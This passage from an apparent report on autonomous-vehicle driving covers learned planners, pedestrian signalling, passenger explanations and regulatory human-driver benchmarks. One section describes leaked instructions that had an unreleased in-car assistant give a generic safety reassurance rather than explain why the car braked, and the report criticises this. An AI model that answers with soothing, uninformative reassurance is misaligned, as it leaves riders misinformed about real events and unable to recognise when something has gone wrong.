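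"Thirty minutes" also understates how much real-world data the method used, because the maps, starting positions and destinations came from 50,000 recorded scenes. With the same anchor but only 10 scenes to practise in, the at-fault rate was 14%. This sort of data still has to be collected, though it is cheaper to collect than recordings of good driving.

The advantage shrinks where coordination is hardest. In the 200 scenes in which the AV's path crossed other paths most often, the 30-minute version had an at-fault rate of 2.6%, close to the 52-day imitation model's 2.7%, but it finished 93% of its trips, compared with 43% for the imitation model. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest that the advantage shrinks because the nine-second training scenes contain too few close encounters.

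The recorded humans in these tests also couldn't react. If an anchored car does something confusing, the recorded driver behind it still drives as she did in the recording. She may hit the car, and the test usually doesn't count the collision as the car's fault. The team also tested against simple simulated drivers that keep a safe distance, but these can't be confused either. Nobody has yet shown that people on a real road find an anchored car easier to predict.

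### Fine-tuning on preferences

An anchor makes a car drive like people in general, while preference fine-tuning adjusts a trained system towards what particular people want. For *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 drivers, who filled in a questionnaire about their background and habits and then drove 20 scenarios in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The researchers used this data to train a network that turns a driver's profile into a set of numbers representing their driving style. These numbers go into a model that already drives from camera images and text, and fine-tuning trains it to adjust its speed and steering to match that style.

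In each situation the model tries four responses, and training shifts it towards those that score above the group's average. To learn a driver's long-term style, it scores responses by their similarity to her own actions. To learn to follow requests such as "I'm late for work", it uses a different score:

reward = *w*₁ × safety + *w*₂ × efficiency + *w*₃ × comfort

The safety score is 1 if the time to a possible collision stays above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The efficiency score falls as the car's speed moves away from a preferred speed, and the comfort score is 1 if steering and acceleration stay within limits. A large language model generates the weights, thresholds and preferred speed for each request, and experts review them.

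The model's driving changed noticeably with the instruction:

| Style requested | Average speed | Travel time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 7.7 m/s | 26.9 s | 67.4% |
| Neutral | 6.3 m/s | 40.8 s | 71.0% |
| Conservative | 6.2 m/s | 47.4 s | 71.6% |

The aggressive car was 25% faster than the conservative one but took 43% less time, so much of the saving presumably came from waiting less. Some of the times may also have been shorter because a crash ended the route. When the road was blocked, the aggressive car overtook at once, while the conservative car waited for the opposite lane to clear. In emergency-braking scenes, one driver's version dropped from 95 to 84 on the benchmark's driving score when told to be aggressive.

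Ten evaluators compared the model's driving with recordings of four of the drivers and rated the similarity between 7.8 and 8.7 out of ten. A 2025 system that adjusts its driving to fixed weights for speed and comfort scored between 3.5 and 6.2. Two of the four drivers were new to the model, so it could generalise to some extent from a questionnaire.

But a person may not want a car that drives the way she does. In the driving-style experiment by Basu and colleagues, students wanted a car that drove more defensively than they did. Wang and colleagues' long-term score measures how closely a car imitates one person, so a car with a perfect score would brake as late as she does. The evaluators could have settled this by also saying which version they would rather ride in.

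### Whose preferences count

The reward in *Drive My Way* has no term for what people outside the car want. The time-to-collision threshold protects them to some degree, but the model uses a lower threshold when the passenger asks for aggressive driving. A passenger who says they are late for work can therefore reduce a cyclist's margin of safety.

Some invented numbers show how the weights add to this. Suppose the car can hang back, for a safety score of 1 and an efficiency score of 0.14, or follow closely, for a safety score of 0 and an efficiency score of 1. Comfort is the same either way. With weights of 0.35 on safety and 0.35 on efficiency, hanging back wins by 0.40 to 0.35. With weights of 0.2 and 0.6, following closely wins by 0.60 to 0.28, so the safety score does not work as a limit, because enough efficiency can outweigh it.

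Passengers may be less selfish than this assumes. In Krügel and Uhl's German survey, a representative sample chose manoeuvres for AVs in everyday traffic, and participants were willing to take risks themselves to benefit other road users. However, they could see the whole scene when they chose, and they were under no pressure to arrive on time. A company that wants to know what its customers would endorse should ask them before the trip, using scenarios that include the cyclist.

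Cautious passengers cause problems for other people as well. Someone who asks for 24 mph in a 35 mph zone gets a relaxing ride but holds up the drivers behind her. If every passenger sets her own driving style, other drivers also can't learn what to expect from the company's cars, since two identical vehicles may behave differently at the same junction.

Some evidence suggests that mixed styles are worse for traffic too. *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* compared five courtesy strategies and found that for two of them, egoism and altruism, the same courtesy from every vehicle worked better than a mixture with the same average. In moderate and heavy traffic, egoism moved vehicles better and more fairly than altruism at the same level of courtesy, but it was less safe. A company that picked one style for its whole fleet would therefore still have to weigh safety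 against traffic flow and fairness.

The passenger should decide things that mostly affect her, such as how quickly the car accelerates on an empty road, how warm it is and whether it takes the motorway. She should not be able to reduce the distance the car keeps from a cyclist. Engineers could enforce this by adding a penalty for discourteous driving that no passenger request can lower, or by fixing the time-to-collision threshold and letting requests change only the comfort limits and the preferred speed below the legal maximum.

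### Safety limits, local practice and officers

The methods differ considerably in what they can guarantee. The table compares them on the demands a driverless taxi faces in an ordinary week.

| Method | Keeps hard safety limits | Follows local practice | Obeys an officer who overrides the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy and social value terms | Yes, if engineers write the limits as constraints and the predictions hold | Only as far as costs learned from local drivers reflect it | Possible, if other software changes the constraints |
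| Explicable policy search | Limits average harm, in the 2025 version | Yes, if local people judge the clips | Only if the clips include officers |
| Imitation | No | Yes, including the bad parts | Only if the recordings include enough officers |
| Anchored self-play | No, only a penalty for crashing | Yes, if the custom appears in the anchor's data | No, in the 2026 study |
| Preference fine-tuning | No, the threshold varies with the request | Follows the passenger's habits instead | Depends on the model it starts from |

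A team can add hard limits to any of these methods with a final check that rejects any trajectory that breaks one, as the top ranks of a rulebook would. But a check that intervenes often will surprise other drivers. If a network trained to imitate people starts to pull out as a person would and the check then stops the car abruptly, the driver behind sees it move off and halt for no apparent reason. Training the network with the check in place should reduce this, because the network can learn not to start manoeuvres that the check would interrupt.

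Anchored self-play looks the most promising for local practice, since a company could record half an hour of driving in each new city. But half an hour is only 200 nine-second clips. If the Pittsburgh left turn shows up in 1 clip in 500, there is a 67% chance that the anchor's data won't contain an example. The company would do better to record at junctions where it already knows that local drivers do something unusual. It would also have to decide which customs to copy, which it can't do from data alone, however much it collects.

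Officers directing traffic are the hardest case. The networks in the 2026 self-play study received the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users and the layout of lanes, lines and road edges. Their inputs didn't include traffic lights, signs or gestures, or distinguish solid lines from dashed ones, so they could hardly respond to an officer waving them across a solid line. *Drive My Way* uses a front camera, but its scenarios cover overtaking, merging, junctions, pedestrians and cars that cut in. It also accepts plain-language instructions from the passenger, who might falsely say that an officer had waved the car through.

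It makes more sense to handle an officer's orders outside the learned part of the planner. Separate software would recognise the order and change the constraints, replacing "stop at the red light" with "cross now" or "stay here". It would have to keep the new constraint in place until the officer lifts it. The anchor in the 2026 study uses only the current scene, so even if engineers gave it hand signals as an input, it would pull the car towards driving on as soon as the officer was out of sight.

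## Making a surprising decision understandable

An AV that brakes for a child only it can detect is right to brake, but it will startle people however well engineers train it on human habits. The company can still help people understand the decision, in ways that depend on who they are. The driver behind may have little more than a second, a pedestrian at the kerb has a few seconds to watch the car approach, and a passenger has the rest of the ride to learn what happened.

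### Legible motion

Motion is *legible* if an observer can infer early what a vehicle intends. The survey *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (2021) credits the usual definition to Dragan and colleagues, who required that the observer predict the goal quickly and confidently. Legible motion helps an observer work out which of several things to expect, while explicable behaviour matches what she already expected.

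The mathematics describes an observer who reasons backwards from the path so far to the goal. For a pedestrian watching a car approach, the car's goal is either to yield or to drive on. Bayes's rule gives her new odds:

odds that it will yield = odds beforehand × (chance of this motion if yielding ÷ chance of this motion if driving on)

A planner can score a trajectory by calculating, at each moment of the approach, the probability a pedestrian would assign to the car's actual decision. It then averages these probabilities, giving more weight to the early moments. A yielding car scores well if the pedestrian becomes confident early that it will yield.

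The next table compares two ways of yielding. The starting speed, distances and braking rates come from an experiment in *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians’ crossing decisions* (Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues, 2023). Both cars stop 2.5 metres from the pedestrian.

| Time | Brakes at once, at 2.0 m/s² | Waits 1.5 seconds, then brakes at 4.4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
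| Start | 40 km/h, 33 m away | 40 km/h, 33 m away |
| 1.5 seconds | 29 km/h, 19 m away | 40 km/h, 17 m away |
| 3 seconds | 18 km/h, 9 m away | 16 km/h, 5 m away |
| Stops after | 5.6 seconds | 4.0 seconds |

Suppose the pedestrian initially thinks the car is equally likely to yield or drive on. She believes that 60% of yielding cars will have slowed noticeably after 1.5 seconds, compared with 5% of cars that are driving on. (Both percentages are invented.) If the car has slowed by then, her estimate of the probability that it is yielding rises to 0.60 ÷ 0.65, or 92%. If it hasn't, her estimate falls to 0.40 ÷ 1.35, or 30%. So even if the car is going to brake late and stop, at that moment, with the car 1.5 seconds away from her, she thinks it probably won't.

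Braking early delays the car by about 1.6 seconds, though it recovers some of that time if the pedestrian crosses sooner and the car never has to stop completely. The driver behind also benefits, because the car ahead slows less than half as hard.

### How pedestrians read a slowing car

Tian and colleagues had 30 people cross a street projected on the walls and floor of a laboratory. Some set off while the car was still far away. They seemed to judge only the gap, and the car's braking style made no difference to them. Among the rest, more crossed before the car had stopped when it braked early, while they tended to wait until it had stopped when it braked late. In a separate task, participants watched parts of the same approaches and guessed whether the car was stopping for them. They guessed better when it braked early.

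Braking early matters more than braking gently. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024) reports that harder braking encouraged more people to cross early, presumably because they could see it. In the gentlest case that Tian and colleagues tested, a car doing 25 km/h lost only about 3 km/h in the first 1.5 seconds, which is easy to miss. Where the car stops may matter too. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026), simulated pedestrians set off sooner when a car braked earlier and stopped farther from the crosswalk. An engineer should therefore make the car brake early and firmly enough for people to notice, and stop well short of the crosswalk.

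People also read low speed as yielding, even when the car isn't slowing down. When a car approached at a steady 25 km/h from six seconds away, nearly 90% of participants at first thought it was giving way. From three seconds away, 65% did. They corrected themselves as it came closer, but on a real street somebody might already have stepped out. An AV that drives slowly as a precaution, but isn't going to stop, can repeatedly give this false impression.

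A pedestrian and a car can also wait for signs from each other. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* recounts how a writer named Fowler would step onto a crosswalk, look at an approaching Waymo and wait to see if it would stop. In one week, more than a dozen drove past him. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. The software may classify somebody who pauses to see what the car will do as somebody who has decided to wait. Fowler complained that the law already required the cars to stop, and no signal would excuse them if they didn't. But a car that slowed early would have obeyed the law and shown him that it was safe to go.

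Legible motion only helps people who are watching. Most research on it has assumed attentive observers, according to *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), which studied people passing a robot in a hallway. A pedestrian looking at her phone won't notice that a car began to brake early.

### Lights and symbols on the outside

Some designers want to add a display that tells people outside the car what it will do. They have proposed light strips, text, projections onto the road and animal-like features. Researchers call these displays external human–machine interfaces, or eHMIs.

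In *Effect of vehicle external acceleration signal light on pedestrian-vehicle interaction*, a signal light helped people most in recognising that a car was speeding up. Without the light, they correctly identified speeding up 67% of the time, steady speed 76% and slowing 94%. With it, the figures were 100%, 97% and 97%. The light made little difference to slowing because people already recognised it well. Such a light might have helped the family who stepped out just as a waiting self-driving car moved off.

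Most studies of displays involve one pedestrian and one car. *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) tested the same display on pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. Forty people in virtual-reality headsets each took all three roles. As pedestrians they crossed a two-lane road, and as cyclists they rode straight ahead past AVs that were turning right. As drivers they turned left at a junction without signs, where German priority rules left each of three vehicles waiting for another. A cyan light band around the AV pulsed slowly to show that it was yielding.

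Everyone tried each role with and without the display, and with three levels of distraction: an empty scene, bystanders, and someone crossing their path. That made 18 runs of 20 to 30 seconds each. The averages were:

| Measure | No display | Light band |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety (−3 to 3) | 0.64 | 1.62 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 3.72 |
| Understanding of the vehicle (1 to 5) | 3.11 | 3.93 |
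| Mental demand (1 to 20) | 10.24 | 7.81 |

The display helped drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, and Colley and colleagues conclude that one design can serve everybody. But it changed how people felt more than what they did. With it, drivers entered the junction 1.3 seconds sooner, cyclists took 1.4 seconds longer to reach their junction, and pedestrians showed no significant difference.

The design probably favoured the display. Colley and colleagues say they didn't explain the light because they wanted to see if people understood it intuitively. But before each run with the display, participants read that the strip would blink as soon as the vehicle intended to let them cross. Before the other runs, they read that the vehicles would not use a display to communicate, which may have lowered their ratings. The participants were also all between 21 and 30.

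Some participants complained that the light came on too late. If it comes on only after the car has stopped, people can already see what it signals. Colley and colleagues recommend turning it on three to five seconds before the car arrives, so the light, like braking, should start early.

### When a display misleads

People can misread a display even when its message is true. One participant in *eHMI for All* liked the blinking but thought it would need an explanation. Small design details, such as the speed of an animation, can also matter. In *A Study on the Effects of the Dynamic Features of Light-Based eHMI*, a car showed an animated light as it slowed down, and people declined to cross in 93 of 640 trials when the animation was fast and 44 of 640 when it was slow. If each company chose its own animation, pedestrians would have to learn them all.

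When several people are present, one may mistake a message meant for another as meant for her. Suppose an AV stops for a pedestrian and its light band starts to pulse. An oncoming driver waiting to turn left may think the AV is yielding to her and turn into the pedestrian's path. A band visible from every side makes this mistake easier. Colley and colleagues gave each participant only one main encounter at a time, and acknowledge that scenes with several road users could cause confusion. Their AV also always yielded, so nobody could be hurt by trusting it.

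In *Hello, is it me you’re Stopping for?*, Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a car's display signals something the car doesn't do. Thirty people in headsets stood at the kerb while two cars approached, and could cross between them. The second car always slowed down, stopping for the pedestrian in 24 of every 30 trials and joining a queue at a traffic light in the other six. In both cases, it showed a slow-pulsing light band, flashing headlights or nothing.

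The researchers counted 14 virtual collisions, all when the car was heading for the queue, and 11 of them happened with flashing headlights. (They excluded one participant whom the car hit in 17 of 18 such trials.) British drivers often flash their headlights to let someone go, although this is not a signal under the official rules, so participants thought they knew what it meant. The light band was new to them, and they crossed about as often with it as with no display. A display that people understand well can therefore do the most harm when it is wrong.

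The car's motion alone was a better guide. With no display, people crossed while the car was still approaching, between 39 and 6 metres away, in 21% of the trials where it was yielding and 11% of those where it wasn't. They also learned to be wary of the headlights, and 13 of the 14 collisions happened in the first two of the three blocks of trials. But a display that people have learned to ignore doesn't help them when it is right. Lee and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which about 30% of people who had got used to a reliable display then collided with a car that signalled it was yielding but drove on.

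In the experiment, both displays came on whenever the second car began to brake. Engineers should instead make a yielding signal come on only when the car has decided to wait for a particular person, and the car should keep waiting while the signal is on.

Waymo's driverless taxis use a display on the roof dome. According to TechSpot's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions*, moving grey and white rectangles mean that the car is yielding to pedestrians, and a yellow figure means that someone is crossing. Waymo (2023) also describes an icon that shows a rider getting in or out, mainly to warn cyclists that a door may open. The yellow figure and the door icon are less risky than a signal that the car will yield because they show something that is already happening. The yellow figure can also show the driver behind why a Waymo has stopped, so that she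 doesn't pull out to pass it.

### What to tell passengers, and when

Passengers say they want explanations. In a survey described in *What's Happening* (2025), 21 of 30 people felt uneasy when they couldn't understand an AV's behaviour, and 27 thought they would trust it much more if it could explain itself. The robotaxi users interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) mostly wanted reasons for unusual events, such as hard braking or a stop that lasted too long. One wanted the car to say it had detected an accident ahead and offer another route. A few also wanted to hear about lane changes. Some robotaxis already gave explanations, but they were minimal and repetitive.

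An explanation should give the cause, since a passenger can already feel that the car is braking. "Child between the parked cars" is more useful than "slowing down". Earlier research cited in *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) found that saying why a vehicle acted can improve understanding and trust more than describing the action alone.

Their own experiment tested when a car should explain events to its passengers. Forty-one people rode in a virtual car while watching the road, doing a phone task interrupted by advertisements, or watching a video on the phone. Under one policy, a recorded voice explained every event as it happened. Under the other, the voice spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or said nothing, depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing. News of a blocked drop-off point, for example, could wait. When both policies called for an explanation,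 the recording was the same.

Passengers found the selective policy more appropriate and much less disruptive, but they didn't trust it more. A company that wants to annoy its riders less should therefore have its cars talk less, but it shouldn't expect this to increase trust. The researchers chose in advance what the voice would do in each of the six situations. A real car would have to work out whether its passenger had seen a pedestrian, and it would sometimes be wrong.

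*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a simpler rule. A large language model triggers an explanation only when the car acts against the passenger's request for a clear safety reason, such as slowing down after being asked to hurry. This avoids many unnecessary explanations. But a passenger who made no request may still want to know why the car stopped so hard, so the rule should also cover sharp braking and long waits. The car can explain less dramatic actions when the passenger asks.

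### Real causes and reassurance

An explanation can sound sensible and be wrong. Given a scene with a cone beside a stopped car, a language model may generate the explanation that the car stopped for the cone, even if the planner stopped it for another reason. An explanation is *faithful* if it gives what actually led to the decision.

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) built faithful explanations into a neural-network planner and tested them in a real car. The original planner proposed several trajectories, scored each for how human-like it was, and chose the one with the highest score. The researchers replaced the scoring part with two parts. The first estimates how well each trajectory fits concepts such as "close to another vehicle", "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The second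 computes the score from those estimates alone, so the concepts are a real cause of the planner's choice. In simulation, the change affected driving performance by less than 1%.

On a closed course, the explanations corrected a safety driver's guesses:

- **Parked cars.** The car kept stopping just before a pick-up area, and the driver thought the area was the reason. The display showed "close to another vehicle". When he moved the car away from some parked cars, it set off again.
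- **A traffic cone.** The car kept braking beside a cone, but the display showed "approaching stopped vehicle". The team took the cone away, and the car still braked. There was no vehicle, so the explanation was faithful to a mistake.
- **A cyclist.** The car stopped safely every time, but the probability for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver became more cautious and started the tests at lower speeds. He was right to, because the planner had been ignoring the cyclist and a separate backup system had stopped the car.

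In an online study with 120 people, those who saw these explanations agreed less with the driver's original wrong guesses (average rating 3.4) than those who saw generic explanations (5.5).

In the cyclist case, the concepts explained the planner's choice, but the backup system stopped the car, so a passenger would need an explanation that covered both. On test data, only 23% of the concepts that the network reported were correct on average. A trained driver looking for faults can tolerate that, but a passenger who keeps hearing about vehicles that aren't there will probably, and perhaps rightly, lose confidence in the car.

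The AI assistant in Waymo's newest vehicles can't faithfully explain their driving. Riders in the Ojai, a purpose-built taxi, can ask Google's Gemini to change the temperature or recommend a coffee shop. But the assistant has no access to real-time driving data, according to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026). If a rider asks why the car just braked, it can only guess or decline to answer.

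An unreleased version of Waymo's Gemini assistant had instructions not to explain or comment on specific driving events, and to make a general statement about safety instead. wongmjane found the instructions in Waymo's app and published them in *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here’s the System Prompt*. The released version may have different instructions. Declining to explain a stop is better than inventing a cause, but a general statement about safety gives the rider no information about the stop.

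An explanation, unlike a reassurance, would have been worded differently if the cause had been different. "Waymo is designed to prioritize safety", one of the approved answers, fits a stop for a child and a stop for a patch of steam equally well, so by Bayes's rule it should leave the rider exactly as unsure as she was about why the car stopped. It may still calm her, and some of the robotaxi users did want emotional support as well as information. But if it calms her, it will also calm her when something is wrong and she should call for help.

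The same instructions mention a view on the car's screen that shows what its sensors have detected. This is more informative, since a passenger who sees a figure appear between two parked cars can work out why the car braked. But when there are a dozen objects on the screen, the view doesn't show which one made the car brake.

### When the driving has to change

None of this helps the driver behind when the AV brakes. In the earlier example of hard braking at 30 mph, a driver following 1.5 seconds behind had 1.23 seconds to react. If she spent one second reading a message on the back of the AV, she would have 0.23 seconds left. The AV has to help her before it brakes. For example, passing a row of parked cars at 20 mph instead of 30 would let it stop in the same distance with less than half the braking force, and she would already have slowed too.

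Explaining a decision also doesn't make it acceptable. A passenger may understand exactly why the car passed so close to a cyclist and still think the decision was wrong. And no explanation would have made it safe for Waymo's cars to drive into closed freeway lanes.

Companies can use explanations to find out which behaviour to change. If explanations often cite the same reason for stops at the same place, engineers should look at that place. The car that wouldn't move near parked vehicles needed a better planner. Even a perfectly faithful explanation would have told its passengers the reason for the delay without fixing it.

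## Testing a vehicle against a human standard

After engineers change a planner, someone has to judge whether the car now drives well enough. Most law on AVs uses a good human driver as the standard. Although this standard is easy to write into a regulation, it is hard to turn into a test.

### Careful and competent drivers

Governments agree on common vehicle rules through a United Nations forum. One of these rules, Regulation 157, covers systems that drive a car on a motorway while the person in the driver's seat can look away but must be ready to take over when asked. Such a system must meet or exceed "the level at which a competent and careful human driver could minimize the risks".

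On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers must support their claim to meet this standard with a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence, and must keep monitoring their cars on the road. They also can't use software that keeps learning as it drives, according to the law firm Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*.

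The rules are set out in two instruments, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, because countries belong to different treaties. UN News (2026) expected the regulation to take effect about a month after adoption, while Britain's Department for Transport expected early 2027. The later date fits the usual timetable for UN Regulations, which gives countries six months to object. Canada must first write the rules into its own law.

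Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles that aims to make the safety of AVs "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without AVs. In its June 2026 draft, the Department for Transport chose "equivalent", partly because nobody had defined a measurable higher standard. According to BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, the consultation was due to close on 9 September and the final statement was due to go to Parliament in 2027.

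A careful and competent driver is better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. But an engineer can't tell from the phrase "careful and competent" how good that driver is. The Department for Transport considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage reduction in collisions. Too few AVs drive in Britain to show whether they have met such a target, and collision figures arrive too late to help decide whether a vehicle should be allowed on the road.

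One way to test a vehicle against a human standard is to choose behaviours that an examiner can look for. Two British agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use to assess human drivers so that it can be applied to autonomous vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, and defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to start training as an examiner.

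One of the British draft principles is that comparisons with human drivers should use data that represent drivers who are unimpaired, paying attention and following traffic rules. A developer would therefore struggle to defend a rolling stop by showing that seven in ten local drivers do the same.

California's notices involve no comparison with a human driver. Since 1 July 2026 a police officer may send a manufacturer a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance "when an alleged traffic violation is observed", according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The DMV then "will investigate the matter and determine what remediation, if any, is required", as The Washington Times (2026) quotes it. If the manufacturer can't fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit. (It restricted Waymo's in November, over freeway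 driving.)

A rolling stop at an empty junction can lead to a notice, but an eight-second wait at the line probably can't, even though the wait is more likely to confuse the driver behind. The British draft covers the wait better because it requires predictable driving.

### The UN's modelled driver

Regulation 157 goes further than the newer standards by including two mathematical models of a competent and careful driver, which regulators can use to decide whether a crash was preventable. Each model is called a *reference driver*. If the reference driver avoids a crash in simulation, the automated car should avoid it too.

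One situation it covers is a cut-in, in which a slower car moves into the lane just ahead. One of the two models, the fixed-delay model, works like this:

1. The other car may wander up to 0.375 metres either side of the middle of its own lane. Beyond that, the modelled driver starts to perceive a cut-in.
2. She takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. She brakes only if she would reach the other car in less than 2 seconds at the current speeds.
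4. Her braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 metres per second squared, close to an emergency stop. She never steers.

Suppose she is travelling at 30 metres a second (67 mph) and the other car at 20, so she gains 10 metres on it every second.

| Stage | Duration | Distance gained on the other car |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the risk and moving to the brake | 1.15 s | 11.5 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.6 s | 5.5 m |
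| Full braking until the speeds match | 1.0 s | 3.9 m |
| **Total** | about 2.8 s | about 21 m |

If the other car is 25 metres ahead when it leaves its wandering zone, the human driver used as the standard avoids it with 4 metres to spare, so an automated car that hit it would fail the test. If the other car is only 18 metres ahead, the human driver hits it, so the crash counts as unpreventable.

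An AV can pass this test easily. One that starts braking after 0.3 seconds and brakes just as hard needs about 12.5 metres. The test does not simulate a driver behind, so the AV passes no matter how much its braking would alarm one.

The modelled driver doesn't seem especially careful, either. If the other car is 40 metres ahead when it leaves the zone, she keeps her speed for 2 seconds, until the gap is down to 20 metres, and then brakes as hard as she can. Most careful drivers would have eased off the accelerator as soon as they saw the car moving over.

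The other model, the fuzzy model, is closer to that. It brakes harder as the threat grows, up to 4 metres per second squared for a moderate risk and 6 when a crash is imminent.

### Comparing the models with people

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which a car cut in and an attentive driver braked in time. The near-crashes came from an American project that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers.

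The researchers reconstructed the other car's path from video. They then removed the human driver's braking, held her car at a constant speed and used each model to determine when to brake.

| Compared with the human driver, the model... | Fixed-delay model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| braked later, without a crash | 24 | 10 |
| braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| did not brake | 4 | 0 |

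The fixed-delay model braked later than the human driver in 27 of the 38 cases. In three of them, the model crashed and the human driver didn't, so a regulator relying on the model would have excused an automated car for crashing in those cases.

The fuzzy model had no crashes, but it tended to brake much earlier than people did. Olleja and colleagues suspect that it is too sensitive to small sideways movements. Cars tuned to match the model might brake whenever a nearby vehicle drifts slightly, which would confuse the drivers behind them.

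The sample somewhat favours the human drivers. Only three of the initial 685 events were crashes, so almost every driver had reacted in time, and some may have been lucky. An equally careful driver might have crashed in one or two of the 38. That could excuse the three crashes, but it less convincingly explains braking late in 27 cases.

Cut-ins are also easy cases in one sense, because nobody gains from a collision. Suryana and colleagues note that this is true of all the UN's reference scenarios, which therefore leave out everyday conflicts of interest, such as how fast to approach a crosswalk with a poor view.

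### When a driver would respond

The fixed-delay model always waits 1.15 seconds. Older rules of thumb were a little more flexible, and allowed only about 0.7 seconds for an event the driver expects. But real traffic rarely has one clear moment from which to measure the delay. For instance, when an oncoming car drifts over the centre line, drivers tend to wait and see whether it goes back, according to *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026). A test that counted this wait as a slow reaction would make careful drivers look incompetent.

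*Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts*, by Engström, Liu and colleagues, describes an approach developed at Waymo that starts from what the driver believed beforehand. Evidence that contradicts this belief builds up, and the driver responds once there is enough of it. The response time therefore varies with the situation.

Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. A driver thinks there is a 2% chance that the car beside her will cut in. It starts to drift towards her, and the movement she sees in each tenth of a second is three times as likely from a car that is cutting in as from one that is only wandering. By Bayes's rule, her odds that it is cutting in triple each time. She passes 90% certainty after 0.6 seconds and moves her foot. If the car had been indicating, she might have started at 50% and, with the same reflexes, reached 90% after 0.2 seconds.

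Researchers can also put a number on the surprise itself. The usual measure, *surprisal*, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to what happened:

surprise = −log₂(probability)

An event with a probability of 0.5 carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of 0.02 about 5.6 bits. In *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023) estimated such probabilities with a neural network trained on real traffic to predict where each road user would be. They compared each vehicle's position with a prediction made a second or two earlier. They showed results for only two events, a sudden cut-in and a car that braked abruptly during a right turn.

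Surprisal can be high even when nobody would be startled by the outcome. For example, if a car is equally likely to end up in any of ten places, each one scores 3.3 bits. The researchers therefore proposed *residual information*, which compares what happened with the most likely outcome and is zero when the most likely outcome occurs.

Waymo has built two reference drivers on these ideas. The older one, NIEON, represents a sober driver who is watching the conflict. In simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, NIEON prevented 62% of the collisions and Waymo's software prevented 75%, according to The Robot Report.

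In June 2026, Waymo introduced a successor called ReD, which also chooses between braking and swerving (Waymo, 2026). *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström et al., 2026) explains how it works. The modelled driver assumes that other vehicles will follow the rules until one visibly breaks them. Her surprise at how badly her current plan suits the situation accumulates, and when it passes a threshold, she makes a new plan.

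The researchers adjusted the model by hand to fit data on how drivers respond when the vehicle ahead brakes or an oncoming car enters their lane. They then tested it without further changes on a third conflict, in which a car fails to give way at a junction, and report that it closely reproduced human behaviour. That is a better test than the UN's fixed-delay model seems to have had before it went into a regulation. However, most of the evidence on swerving comes from simulators, and the other vehicle in the model never reacts to the driver. Several of the researchers work for Waymo, which uses the model to evaluate its own cars.

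### Measuring how surprising the AV is

Engineers can also use the same measure to assess how surprising an AV's own driving would be to other people. This directly measures predictive expectation, and a computer can apply it to every mile the fleet drives.

A low score doesn't make a decision right, though. At the Connecticut stop signs, an observer who had learned the local frequencies would be surprised as follows:

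| What the car does | Share of drivers | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Rolls through | 71% | 0.5 bits |
| Stops fully | 24% | 2.1 bits |
| Doesn't slow to a roll or stop | 5.5% | 4.2 bits |

The legal stop scores four times as high for surprise as the illegal roll, so training a car to keep surprise low would have the same drawback as training it to imitate people.

The score also depends on what the imagined observer can see. If an AV brakes for a child between parked cars, a network that receives everything the AV's sensors detect will rate the braking as unsurprising. To measure how surprising it is to a driver behind who can't see the child, engineers have to remove the child from the network's input.

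### The Santa Monica collision

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody in it hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives a first account of the crash. The NTSB investigates crashes but doesn't regulate vehicles. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and ran into the road between that car and a large SUV in front of it. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked, but the area near its front right headlight hit her, and she had minor injuries.

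Waymo's car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her, according to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). The company's model estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph carries less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. The post doesn't give the reaction time or braking assumed in the model.

The comparison starts when the girl appears, with both drivers already doing 17 mph. It therefore leaves out what a careful driver would have done on the way there. A car that brakes steadily over a given distance loses a fixed amount of speed squared, which makes it possible to estimate how much this matters:

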